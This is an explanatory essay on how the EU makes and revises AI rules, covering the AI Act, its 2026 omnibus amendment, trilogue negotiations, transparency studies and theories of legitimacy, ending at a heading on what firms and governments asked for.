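# Revising AI rules quickly while keeping them accountable

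## How AI rules are made and revised in the EU, and what makes them legitimate

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly. Lawmakers took about three years to agree on it, from the proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024. An amending regulation of July 2026, the AI omnibus (an omnibus is a single act that amends several laws at once), postponed some of the Act's heaviest duties before they applied. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The amendment took eight months from proposal to publication. Lawmakers who work this quickly can respond sooner to a new harm, but they have less time for evidence, consultation and public scrutiny. How much of these they keep depends largely on the procedure they follow.

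### The ordinary legislative procedure

Most EU laws come out of the ordinary legislative procedure, which Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* lays down. Three institutions take part. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, with 720 directly elected members, and the Council, which brings together ministers from the national governments, must then agree on one identical text. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* describes these stages:

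1. The Commission submits a proposal. Its own rules have long called for an impact assessment first (a study of the options and their likely effects) whenever it expects the effects to be significant.
2. In Parliament the proposal goes to a committee. One political group names a rapporteur, who drafts the committee's report and leads the file to the end. The other groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to speak for them.
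3. At first reading Parliament votes by simple majority, usually on the committee's report. The Council either accepts Parliament's text, which then becomes law, or adopts a position of its own. No deadline binds either institution.
4. At second reading each has three months, plus one more if needed. Parliament now needs an absolute majority, currently 361 votes, to amend or reject the Council's text.
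5. If the Council cannot accept all of Parliament's amendments, a conciliation committee negotiates a joint text, which both institutions must confirm.

Conciliation is now almost never used. In the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, every file ended at first reading or at an "early" second reading, in which Parliament approves the Council's position without changing it. The institutions can finish this early because they bargain beforehand in trilogues, which are closed, informal meetings where negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a common text. Del Monte explains in *Understanding trilogue* that the Treaties do not mention trilogues. The institutions began holding them in the 1990s and wrote rules for them later.

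A trilogue usually comes before Parliament's first-reading vote. The committee adopts its report and decides to open talks, and the report becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate. The decision is announced to the plenary (the full assembly), and a tenth of the members can demand a vote on it. Sometimes the plenary amends the proposal itself, and those amendments become the mandate. Once the negotiators have a deal, the committee approves it in a single vote, the plenary votes, and the Council adopts the same text. Members may still table amendments at that stage, but any amendment that passes reopens negotiations with the Council, and most deals go through without substantial change.

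The AI omnibus followed this path. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026 and replaced them on 16 June with a position that corresponds to the final act (European Parliament, 2026). First reading has no time limit, so the same procedure could take three years for the AI Act and eight months for its amendment. The Treaty neither requires nor forbids the faster pace. The institutions choose it, and they can save time only by shortening preparation, committee work or negotiation.

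### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. At the highest level of risk, it bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They are either AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, or AI for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas including hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. Some other systems have only transparency duties, and the rest are subject to no new rules. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have their own chapter, which Parliament and the Council added to the Commission's proposal. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the current start dates for its different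 parts. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 and most other provisions since 2 August 2026. The ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, started on 2 December 2026. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

### How a rule can change after adoption

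The EU can make or revise AI rules by five routes: a new law, a delegated act, a standard or code, a review, and an expiry date. These differ greatly in who decides and in what happens if nobody acts.

Some parts of the Act can change only through a new law. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) confirms that the list of bans is one of them. Adding a tenth ban would require a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

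The list of high-risk uses is easier to change, because the Commission can do it by delegated act, a binding measure that amends specified parts of a law. It may add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the AI omnibus, restates the controls on this power. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the power. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews for another five unless either opposes the extension.

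Standards and codes change what a company does to comply with the law without changing the law's text. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching duty. Codes of practice are weaker and give no such presumption. Neither Parliament nor the Council votes on a standard's content, although the standard may be the only version of the rule that matters day to day to an engineer at a small firm.

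The AI Act's review clause (European Commission, *Article 112*) requires the Commission to check the bans and the high-risk uses once a year. The Commission must also report on the listed areas by August 2028, on the whole Act by August 2029 and on enforcement by August 2031. These reviews don't change the Act by themselves, and the Commission has to propose amendments only where it thinks them appropriate.

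For its first yearly check, the Commission consulted the member states and ran a public consultation in June and July 2025, which drew 547 responses. It also sorted 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had logged between January 2024 and May 2025. Most member states saw no reason to change either list so soon. The Commission marked a number of practices for monitoring, including companion chatbots, and found one potential gap in the bans: AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the incident database draws mostly on media coverage and the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question about new bans as satisfied with the existing ones. The report also came out on 20 May 2026, about a year after the last incident it covered. Four weeks later, Parliament voted for the ban on sexual images,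 in a text that the institutions were already negotiating when the report appeared. The review therefore probably didn't prompt the ban, though it did support it with an official finding.

A law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses if lawmakers do nothing, while a law that is only subject to review continues. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years but renews automatically unless vetoed, so it works more like a review than a sunset clause.

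### Agility and three kinds of legitimacy

Agility here means the ability to change a rule soon after a new harm or new evidence appears, and it can be measured roughly in months. Legitimacy is harder to define. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, starts from its effect, which is that people who regard a government as legitimate feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their own interests, even where they could easily avoid the sanctions. The need for justification therefore grows with the stakes. A product ban, or permission for the police to scan a crowd with algorithms, needs more justification than a new reporting template.

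Scharpf distinguishes two sources of this acceptance. Input legitimacy, or government "by the people", comes from institutions responding to what citizens want, through participation and elections. Output legitimacy, or government "for the people", comes from policies that solve common problems effectively. The distinction was already central to *Governing in Europe*, where Scharpf (1999) argued that economic and legal integration was weakening national governments' capacity to solve problems and, with it, their democratic legitimacy. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) reads Scharpf as concluding that the EU has to rely on output legitimacy because Europeans lack the collective identity that input legitimacy requires.

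Vivien Schmidt, also a political scientist, thought that the pair left out what happens inside the institutions between citizens' demands and the finished policy. Schmidt called the quality of this process throughput legitimacy, or governing "with the people". *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2012) lists the criteria as efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to interest consultation. This means that decision-makers answer for the result, citizens can get the information, and organised groups of citizens get a hearing that can affect the outcome.

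On Schmidt's account, input legitimacy in the EU comes largely from national politics, while the EU level relies mainly on output and throughput. Quick amendments can come before there is any output to judge. The omnibus, for example, moved duties that no company had yet had to meet, so there were no results to justify the change. In such cases, legitimacy depends more on throughput, the quality of the procedure. Schmidt suggested in 2010 that the three kinds of legitimacy can strengthen one another and need not trade off. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, added that throughput is indispensable but no substitute for the other two. A well-documented procedure therefore does not make a rule legitimate if the rule fails to protect anyone.

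### The case for speed and the case against it

People remain exposed to a harm until there is a rule against it. The European Commission concluded in its review that the Act's original bans on manipulative and exploitative AI did not cover systems that make fake nude images, because these systems do not manipulate the person in the picture. Each extra month of procedure prolonged that gap, though criminal law or other EU rules may have covered part of it.

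Delay also benefits companies with harmful products on sale, which earn from them while lawmakers deliberate and can usually wait longer than the people they harm. Under the AI Act, the advantage can last, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Each month of postponement therefore adds to the stock of exempt systems, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 in any case. Scharpf's work gives a more general reason for impatience. He argues that safeguards against the abuse of power create more points at which someone can block a decision, which reduces a system's capacity to act.

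The opposing case is that fast rules may rest on thin evidence and on the views of people who already have access to rule-makers. The EU-law scholar Alberto Alemanno makes this case in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), which criticises the Commission's April 2026 changes to its Better Regulation rules on gathering evidence and consulting. The Commission now reserves full impact assessments for major new laws and substantial revisions. It may shorten the usual twelve-week public consultation by up to six weeks if it has already issued a call for evidence, and urgent proposals can skip more steps. The Commission presents the shorter consultation as a remedy for stakeholder fatigue. Alemanno objects that the Commission itself classifies each proposal, and so chooses the standard of evidence it will have to meet. Alemanno also expects narrower consultations to favour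 well-resourced groups, which can respond in any format and on any timeline.

Frequent change also weakens legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know in advance what the law asks of them. Fernandes da Silva Ranchordas (2015) argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that the principle still allows laws to change. Some gradual or temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep the law in step with society, and that gives people enough certainty in the long run. The argument concerns sunset clauses and experimental laws, which are temporary rules that lawmakers adopt to test a measure. Both carry an end date known from the start. The argument applies less well to the AI omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk deadline it moved. For months beforehand, companies could not be sure which date would hold. Parliament and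 the Council gave legal certainty as their reason for bringing the regulation into force so quickly. By late July, moving quickly probably did serve legal certainty, but largely because the decision had come so late.

Advocates of speed and defenders of full procedure both worry that people with money and staff will have an advantage, and both may be right. A large firm can outwait a slow procedure, and it can also answer a short consultation in days. How long a procedure takes is therefore a poor guide to its fairness. The AI Act took three years, and its negotiators still settled the text behind closed doors. It seems more useful to look at which steps lawmakers kept and which they dropped.

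### Five questions for each case

1. Did lawmakers publish evidence before the decision? An impact assessment, or some more modest study, helps critics only if they can read it before the vote. Under the 2026 rules the Commission can, in the most urgent cases, publish its analysis up to three months after the proposal. Parliament and the Council may still be able to use it then, if they are not moving just as fast.

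2. Who had access? This covers the firms, governments, agencies and campaign groups that reached the people drafting the text, and how much time each of them had. Even an open consultation tilts. Of the 547 responses in 2025, 150 came from companies and 93 from associations, against 56 from civil society organisations and five from consumer organisations.

3. Could outsiders see the text while it could still change? Del Monte recounts how four civil society organisations asked for the latest working table from the negotiations on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. In 2023 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, stressed that timing is the key in such requests, because citizens who want to influence a law need the documents while talks are under way. An EU court had ruled in 2018, in a case brought by Emilio De Capitani, that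 institutions must judge requests for documents from ongoing trilogues one by one and may refuse only with a specific justification.

4. Did anyone check the final text? An impact assessment covers the Commission's proposal, and negotiators can rewrite a proposal heavily or add to it, as they did with the chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament then votes on the deal as a package. A check at this stage could come from the institutions' lawyers, from an outside body or from a fresh assessment of the compromise, and what matters is that it happens before the vote.

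5. What forces a second look? The answer depends on what happens if everyone stays passive. Under the AI Act's review clause the Commission must write a report, and the rule stands whatever the report concludes. A sunset clause asks more of lawmakers, since they have to vote to keep the rule alive, although they can cast that vote in a hurry too.

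## What studies of trilogues have found

What happens in trilogues largely determines who has access to the drafters, whether outsiders can see a text while it can still change, and whether anyone checks the final version. Researchers have studied these meetings for about twenty years, mostly from outside the room. They have counted files, watched recordings of committee meetings and, in three projects between 2015 and 2020, held about 170 interviews with people who took part in the talks or tried to follow them. They agree fairly well on how the meetings work but know much less about how the secrecy affects the laws.

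### How trilogues became the normal route

Parliament became a co-legislator in 1993, but the Council, which had long decided without it, was slow to adjust. If the two failed to agree in conciliation, the Council could reinstate its own text, which Parliament could only accept or reject whole. In July 1994 Parliament rejected one such text, a directive on access to telephone networks, and the Council never reinstated its own text again. *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* (Dionigi and Koop, 2017), a study for the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, dates the first trilogues to the second half of 1994. Conciliation meetings had thirty or more people, which made bargaining hard, so the institutions began to hold small meetings beforehand. In 1999 the Amsterdam Treaty made it possible to finish a law at first reading, and negotiators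 began to hold small meetings at that stage too.

The standard statistic, from Parliament, is the share of files that closed at first or early second reading. It rose from 54% in 1999 to 2004 to 97% in 2014 to 2016, according to Brandsma (2018), in *Transparency of EU informal trilogues through public feedback in the European Parliament*. That share includes files that closed early without negotiation. Dionigi and Koop counted 1,392 files from July 1999 to December 2016, and called a file an early agreement only if negotiators had settled it in a trilogue. By that definition, early agreements made up 7.7% of files in 1999 to 2004, 63.2% in the next term, 83.8% in 2009 to 2014 and 74% in the first half of the term after that. So most files that closed early in 1999 to 2004 had needed no trilogue deal. Even in 2014 to 2016 about a quarter of all files did without one, and these were mostly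 simple, such as trade preferences for Moldova or the repeal of an obsolete act.

Early agreement may have spread because first reading has no deadlines and lower voting thresholds, so both sides gain by settling there. Growing trust between negotiators may also have helped, as may the wish of each Council presidency, which a member state holds for six months, to finish many laws during its term. However, Dionigi and Koop cite work by Christine Reh and colleagues, who found that early agreement was no more likely on files the presidency had named as priorities. Reh and colleagues also found it no more likely on technical, uncontroversial files than on contested ones, although Parliament had offered the number of technical files as one reason for the trend.

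Del Monte reports 973 trilogues in the 2019 to 2024 term. Parliament and the Council concluded 415 files, 118 of them without any trilogue, compared with 28 of 401 in the previous term. The 297 files that did need trilogues averaged a little over three each, though one regulation on regional funds needed 54. *In the shadow of public opinion* (Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, 2019) gives a similar average of three for earlier years, when talks typically lasted six months.

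Del Monte attributes the rise in files without trilogues to codifications, which merge an old law with its amendments, and to more frequent use of Parliament's urgent procedure. Lawmakers can therefore move faster than a trilogue allows by accepting the Commission's text largely unchanged. This avoids secret bargaining, but Parliament gives up most of its chance to change the text.

### How a trilogue runs

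Parliament rarely refuses its negotiators a mandate. From 2019 to 2024, its committees adopted 187 mandates at first reading, according to Del Monte. Members challenged 20 of these in plenary and lost every time. The plenary set another 93 mandates itself.

The Council's presidency negotiates for all the member states. It gets its mandate either from Coreper, the committee of national ambassadors in Brussels, or from the ministers, whose agreed position the Council calls a general approach. The Council's rules of procedure did not mention any of this when Dionigi and Koop interviewed 18 officials and politicians in April 2017. Council interviewees thought the lack of written rules gave the presidency useful flexibility. They also said a presidency that strayed from its mandate would soon be found out, because other delegations had their own contacts in the room.

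Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood, in earlier work that Brandsma summarises, describe talks that run on several levels at once, with political trilogues at the top and technical meetings and bilateral talks underneath. In political trilogues, the rapporteur, the shadow rapporteurs and often the committee chair meet the presidency and the Commission. In technical meetings, staff of the three institutions go through the text line by line. In bilateral talks, the rapporteur meets only the presidency. Parliament's rules on who must be present cover only the political trilogues, so they don't apply to much of the work.

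In 63 interviews between 2015 and 2020, which focused on laws that need scientific or technical knowledge, people who had taken part in trilogues said that technical meetings settled most matters and that a political trilogue sometimes did little more than confirm the result. In principle, staff prepare the decisions and politicians make them. None of the interviewees could give a firm test for what counts as technical. A definition that seems routine may become the main dispute within days, and a point that seemed settled can reopen, because nothing is final until the whole text is agreed.

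The negotiators track all this in the four-column document. The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position. Officials enter compromises, possible solutions and open disagreements in the fourth, the only column that changes during the talks. The institutions keep no joint minutes, so this table is the closest thing to a shared record of how a law came about.

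After each trilogue, the presidency sends the updated table to all the national delegations and briefs them in person. Parliament's negotiators must also report back to their committee or, if it cannot meet in time, to the coordinators of the political groups.

Members almost never undo a deal once the negotiators have reached it, either in the single committee vote or in plenary. One parliamentary assistant who had followed more than thirty trilogues had never seen anyone reopen a provisional deal, and an ambassador could recall one case in three years, over car emissions. Party discipline is part of the reason. Dionigi and Koop cite a study by Edoardo Bressanelli and colleagues, which found that the centrist groups voted more cohesively on trilogue deals than on other texts, while groups further from the centre did not.

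### What the public hears during the talks

Brandsma could measure the openness of trilogues without attending them because Parliament's negotiators had a duty to report back to their committees. Those committees normally meet in public and stream their meetings online, so the public can usually watch these reports. The reports were also the only formal way for the public to learn about a trilogue during the talks.

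Brandsma asked Parliament's secretariat for its unpublished list of trilogues from the first half of 2017, which covered 111 meetings on 50 files. Brandsma left out 15 meetings on files that several committees handled together, because it was unclear which committee should have heard the report on the talks. For each of the remaining 96 trilogues, Brandsma watched the recording of the next committee meeting, and also of the one after it if the first took place only a day or two after the trilogue. Brandsma counted a report as explaining the talks if it named specific points that the institutions wanted or had won, and as justifying them if it gave reasons. Brandsma also noted whether the speaker focused on Parliament's own negotiators or covered the other institutions too.

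| Report to the committee | What it contained | Trilogues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or too late | | 52 | 54.2% |
| Poor | No specific points and no reasons | 17 | 17.7% |
| Mediocre | Specific points, mainly Parliament's | 9 | 9.4% |
| Fair | Specific points from all sides | 9 | 9.4% |
| Good | Points and reasons, mainly Parliament's | 8 | 8.3% |
| Excellent | Points and reasons from all sides | 1 | 1.0% |

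Committees differed widely:

| Committee | Trilogues | Reported in public and on time |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Liberties | 20 | 25% |
| Economic and Monetary Affairs | 13 | 69% |
| Transport | 9 | 0% |
| Industry, Research and Energy | 8 | 38% |
| Internal Market | 6 | 83% |
| International Trade | 6 | 100% |
| Budgets | 6 | 33% |
| Environment | 5 | 40% |
| Regional Development | 5 | 100% |
| Employment | 5 | 20% |
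| Fisheries | 5 | 0% |
| Agriculture | 4 | 75% |
| Legal Affairs | 3 | 67% |
| Culture and Education | 1 | 100% |

Some of the gaps in reporting were a matter of policy. The transport committee discussed its trilogues with the cameras off, and the fisheries committee never mentioned them. Others look like carelessness. In four cases the chair or rapporteur was away and nobody stood in, and in four more the agenda listed a report that nobody gave. The civil liberties committee was overloaded, and its rapporteurs tended to report on several trilogues at once, weeks later. Hardly anyone asked questions, except in the agriculture committee.

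The sample covers six months, and the numbers for individual committees are very small. The environment committee might have reached 100% if its chair had not missed one meeting. Some negotiators may also have complied with the rules by briefing the group coordinators in private, where the public could not hear them. These details hardly affect the overall result, though. Someone who watched every relevant committee meeting would have heard both what the negotiators were doing and why for 9 of the 96 trilogues.

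### Whether rapporteurs gain power

In 2004, as early agreements began to spread, Henry Farrell and Adrienne Héritier warned that such agreements would strengthen the rapporteur at the expense of other members. A rapporteur who relays information between the Council and Parliament can filter what each learns about the other and frame the options to suit a personal agenda. Scholars have debated this warning ever since, and Brandsma treats the question as open.

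Parliament changed its rules in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2024, and every political group may now send a shadow rapporteur to the talks. The committee chair or a vice-chair presides. Since July 2024 the rapporteur may do so only if neither can attend, and only after informing Parliament's President. Chairs' involvement varies. Roederer-Rynning and Greenwood found that chairs of the economic affairs committee acted as lead negotiators and guarded the mandate closely, while the transport chair typically turned up near the end.

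These rules make it harder for a rapporteur to strike a deal without the other groups knowing. They do less to limit the power that comes from knowing the file, which came up often in the 63 interviews. On a technical law, a political group may have a view on whether there should be more or less European supervision but none on the definitions. The rapporteur, sometimes with the most important shadow rapporteur, then makes the choices. An assistant, an adviser from the political group and a committee official turn them into text. One member guessed that a third to a half of colleagues knew what they were voting on, which fits with how seldom anyone questions the reports to committee.

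Influence can also come from outside Parliament. The Commission's official role in trilogues is to help Parliament and the Council agree. But one assistant recalled that after the first trilogue, a Commission official asked privately what Parliament would need for a deal. The assistant suggested a possible compromise and later wondered who had really been exercising power.

### Speed and quality

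Early agreement should save time because it removes whole stages of the procedure. Dionigi and Koop measured the days from the Commission's proposal to the signing of the law. From 1999 to 2016, files with a trilogue deal took 579 days on average, compared with 717 for the rest. The gap was widest from 2004 to 2009, almost vanished in the next term, and then reversed, with trilogue files taking longer.

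| Term | Share of files with a trilogue deal | Average days with a deal | Average days without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 7.7% | 430 | 715 |
| 2004–2009 | 63.2% | 503 | 856 |
| 2009–2014 | 83.8% | 585 | 598 |
| 2014–2016 | 74% | 818 | 339 |

This does not mean that trilogues became slow. As they became the default, the files without them were increasingly the easy ones that needed no discussion. The figure of 818 days also includes many files left over from the previous Parliament. Over the whole period, leftover files took 961 days on average, against 529 for files that began and ended within one term. Dionigi and Koop think that trilogues probably did shorten lawmaking as a whole, because the average for all files fell from 693 days to 587 over three terms while the EU took in new members and passed more laws. That is reasonable, but it rests on the average falling at the same time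 as trilogues spread.

The AI Act took about twice the 529-day average, and its 2026 amendment took less than half of it. Both went through trilogues, so trilogues alone don't determine how long a law takes.

Quality is harder to measure. Dionigi and Koop record a common complaint from trade unions, banks and others that negotiators add important provisions that no impact assessment has covered. Parliament's record supports the complaint. It can order a new assessment of its own substantial amendments, but it did so six times in the 2009 to 2014 term, when it concluded 481 files, and twice in the following two and a half years. For example, the Council wanted a carbon dioxide limit for vans of 155 grams per kilometre and Parliament wanted 140. They settled on 147, which nobody assessed. Several car makers complained that the negotiators had been more anxious to avoid a second reading than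 to find the right number.

Still, Dionigi and Koop point out that lawmakers can add an unassessed provision at any stage, with or without a trilogue. They could not test the suspicion that negotiators finish sooner by leaving hard questions to the Commission's delegated acts, because too few comparable files without trilogues remained.

In the 63 interviews, the complaints were more about drafting. Participants described "where appropriate" going into a text to win over one government and "if necessary" to win over another. Some said that negotiators knowingly let unclear wording through at the end if it helped to close the file. One described a request to check a hundred pages in two days. These are recollections, and people tend to remember the worst cases. But haste could plausibly damage a law this way, if the specialists who could spot a mistake don't get time to read the text.

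### The Ombudsman, the De Capitani case and what is public now

Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into trilogues on her own initiative in May 2015. She inspected two files, on clinical trials and on mortgage credit, in each of the three institutions to see what documents the talks produced, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman opens investigation to promote transparency of "trilogues"* (2015). The institutions replied that how lawmaking was organised was outside her remit.

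The European Ombudsman's decision of July 2016 found no maladministration but proposed that the institutions publish the dates of trilogues, summary agendas, their opening positions and the names of the people representing them. The four-column document could be published after the talks ended, because she accepted that negotiators need room to deliberate. That timing helps voters hold their representatives to account, but it doesn't help people who want to change the text. The Council seems to have circulated the decision as "LIMITE", its marking for restricted documents, since its October 2016 note corrects the marking (Council of the European Union, *Decision of the European Ombudsman setting out proposals following her strategic inquiry*, 2016).

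Emilio De Capitani, who had run the secretariat of Parliament's civil liberties committee, went further. After retiring, he asked Parliament for the tables from ongoing talks on justice, home affairs and data protection. Parliament gave him five in full and withheld the fourth column of two others. It argued that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making, that the public would put pressure on the negotiators and that the subjects were sensitive. In March 2018 the EU's General Court rejected all three arguments in case T-540/15. It treated trilogues as part of the legislative procedure and held that an institution could refuse disclosure only if there was a specific, foreseeable risk. Del Monte notes that the court also found that Parliament's required reports back to committee did not make up for the lack of transparency without detailed and uniform minutes. Brandsma's figures,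 published later that year, give that finding a good deal of support.

Scholars disagree about what the judgment requires. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning read it as bringing trilogue documents under the rule that institutions should publish legislative papers in a register without waiting for a request. Brandsma thinks the Court left open whether the institutions must publish the documents or only answer requests for them. The institutions have acted as if they only had to answer requests. Requests often take months, and by then the talks may be over.

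For a long time it was hard even to find out whether a trilogue was taking place. In April 2022 a researcher tried to learn which of the EU's big climate proposals had reached trilogues. Parliament's enquiry service replied that no website listed ongoing trilogues and suggested a search that returned 151 files, each of which had to be checked by hand. The researcher eventually got the answer from a member of Parliament on social media and from a rapporteur met by chance in an airport security queue.

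Transparency has improved somewhat since then. In April 2024 the three institutions launched the EU Law Tracker, which follows each proposal through the stages of the procedure. By April 2025, according to Del Monte, Parliament was publishing its mandates and the names of its main negotiators, and the Council had committed in 2020 to publishing its mandates and progress reports. The institutions still did not routinely publish the fourth column. In an inquiry that began in October 2023, the Ombudsman concluded that the Council and the Commission released many legislative documents but continued to apply the exceptions to disclosure too broadly. Outsiders can now usually find each side's opening position and, once the law is published, the outcome. To learn what happened in between, they need a successful request for documents or a contact in the negotiations.

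### Do negotiators need privacy?

Negotiators defend holding trilogues in private by arguing that people compromise more easily when nobody is watching. An early concession often makes sense only because the negotiator expects a favour later. A negotiator who had to explain it in public right away might refuse to make it, or might start playing to the audience. Dionigi and Koop add that full publicity could push the real bargaining into informal conversations outside the meetings. Some parliamentary officials told them that publishing agendas would mainly help rich lobby groups, which have the staff to study them, and leave consumer groups further behind.

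Some anecdotes suggest that openness makes lawmaking less efficient. A lobbyist for an industry association told Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning that national delegations had become guarded again after the news outlet Politico arrived in Brussels and began reporting on their talks. After the De Capitani judgment, a lawyer in the Commission's Legal Service predicted that officials might hesitate to write compromises into the fourth column early on. But Brandsma found in 2018 that researchers had hardly tested the trade-off between openness and efficiency, although both scholars and the institutions treated it as fact. The courts have also been sceptical. The Council once refused to reveal which governments had taken which positions on a draft, arguing that public pressure would reduce their flexibility. It lost in 2013, and the Court of Justice observed that governments often move away from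 their opening positions anyway.

Another difficulty is that trilogues are not fully closed. Most of the people Dionigi and Koop interviewed said that some interest groups got the evolving tables through their contacts. European Digital Rights, a campaign group, followed the talks on the EU's data protection regulation through leaked Council papers. In practice, then, confidentiality mainly affects which outsiders see the text.

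Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning have the best evidence on how outside groups get information about trilogues. They held 87 interviews between June 2017 and January 2019 with lobbyists, campaigners, diplomats, members of Parliament and their staff, and their 2019 article draws mainly on the lobbyists and campaigners. A trade union official told them repeatedly that anyone with an office in Brussels could get the information. Contacts traded it for something useful, such as technical analysis or political intelligence, and shared more with groups that wanted the same result. Environmental campaigners with enough staff could get information this way as well as industry could. One campaigner described carrying messages between Parliament and the Council and almost negotiating on a negotiator's behalf.

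Access got worse towards the end of a file, when the text changed too fast even for business associations with good networks to follow. Public affairs consultancies, whose clients are mostly businesses, were the exception, and one said that it did not lack information at all. Even when campaigners got information, they sometimes couldn't use it to stir up a public debate because they had learned it in confidence.

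These findings are presented as preliminary, and lobbyists are not neutral sources on their own access. The evidence suggests that secrecy favours people with a permanent presence in Brussels, and that the advantage narrows to consultancies and their clients as the talks speed up. It does not show a simple bias towards industry. It also does not show that better-informed groups got the laws they wanted, because none of these studies traced a change in a law's text to a leaked table.

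The argument for privacy is strongest for an institution's own tactics. In a later case, the Ombudsman accepted that the Council could black out its red lines and fallback options but said it should release provisional compromises on request. The argument for keeping those compromises private looks weak. If a consultant can read the fourth column the same day and a patients' group in Lisbon cannot, publishing it would probably do the negotiators little harm, because the people most likely to put pressure on them have already seen it.

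### How far this applies to AI laws

The main studies all rest on evidence from before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Dionigi and Koop's figures stop in December 2016, Brandsma's stop in June 2017, and the last interviews date from 2020. Some of the rules have changed since then, and two features of the AI Act make it risky to apply the results to it.

The internal market and civil liberties committees led Parliament's work on the AI Act together. Brandsma left out joint files like this one, and in 2017 one of the two committees reported publicly on 83% of its trilogues and the other on 25%. Neither figure is much of a guide to how often a joint team would report.

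The other is who has the expertise. In the interviews about technical files, which covered subjects like vehicle emissions, medical equipment and energy efficiency, members and their staff said they had relied on lobbyists because Parliament employs few experts of its own. Researchers who examined 1,413 amendments to parts of REACH, the EU's chemicals law, traced 61% of them to lobbyists. In AI, much of the relevant evidence about a model belongs to the company that built it, so the dependence may well be greater, though none of these studies measured that.

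Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning also observe that Parliament's negotiators tend to hold out on a few issues that voters recognise and give way to the Council on technical detail. An AI law contains many issues of both kinds, such as police use of face recognition and the computing threshold at which a model counts as especially risky. Only the record of the negotiations can show whether the pattern held in December 2023, when negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models, or in the 2026 talks on postponing the high-risk duties.

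## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, written during the negotiations

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated an AI system according to its intended use, such as hiring. It had no rules for a model that can write a job advert, a poem or a computer program, and so has no single intended use. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* attributes this gap to the Commission having written the proposal before the first generative AI tools reached the public. Parliament and the Council therefore wrote the chapter on these models themselves, without an impact assessment that covered it. In the last ten days of the talks, they changed the chapter's best-known number tenfold.

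### How the chapter took shape

The Council started work on the gap before ChatGPT existed. Its Czech presidency, in the second half of 2022, proposed that general-purpose AI usable for high-risk purposes should meet all the high-risk duties, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and ministers agreed the Council's position a few days later, too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it much. Under that position, the Commission would work out how the high-risk requirements applied to these systems through an implementing act, which it adopts under the supervision of a committee of national officials.

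Six months later, in June 2023, Parliament adopted a new Article 28b on "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. It gave developers duties that applied before anyone built the model into a product. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) summarised these as assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. Parliament wrote the duties into the text itself, which left less for the Commission to decide.

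The negotiators had to merge rules for systems in high-risk uses with rules for the models underlying them. In October 2023 they moved towards a compromise from the Spanish presidency, with light duties for all models and stricter ones for the most powerful. About two weeks later, at a technical meeting on 10 November, several large member states, including France and Germany, asked the presidency to withdraw the approach, and Parliament's representatives walked out, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. The negotiators made no progress at another technical meeting on 27 November, Agence Europe reported in *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

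The next day, the Spanish presidency sent the national ambassadors a complete draft chapter and asked for a new mandate. The last trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators agreed provisional terms for general-purpose models early the next morning and reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks, by Agence Europe's count. That night, in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, called the length of the session a sign of a vibrant democracy. Critics could also see it as a sign of haste, but for this chapter, the eight days ambassadors had to consider the draft are more revealing.

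### What firms and governments asked for

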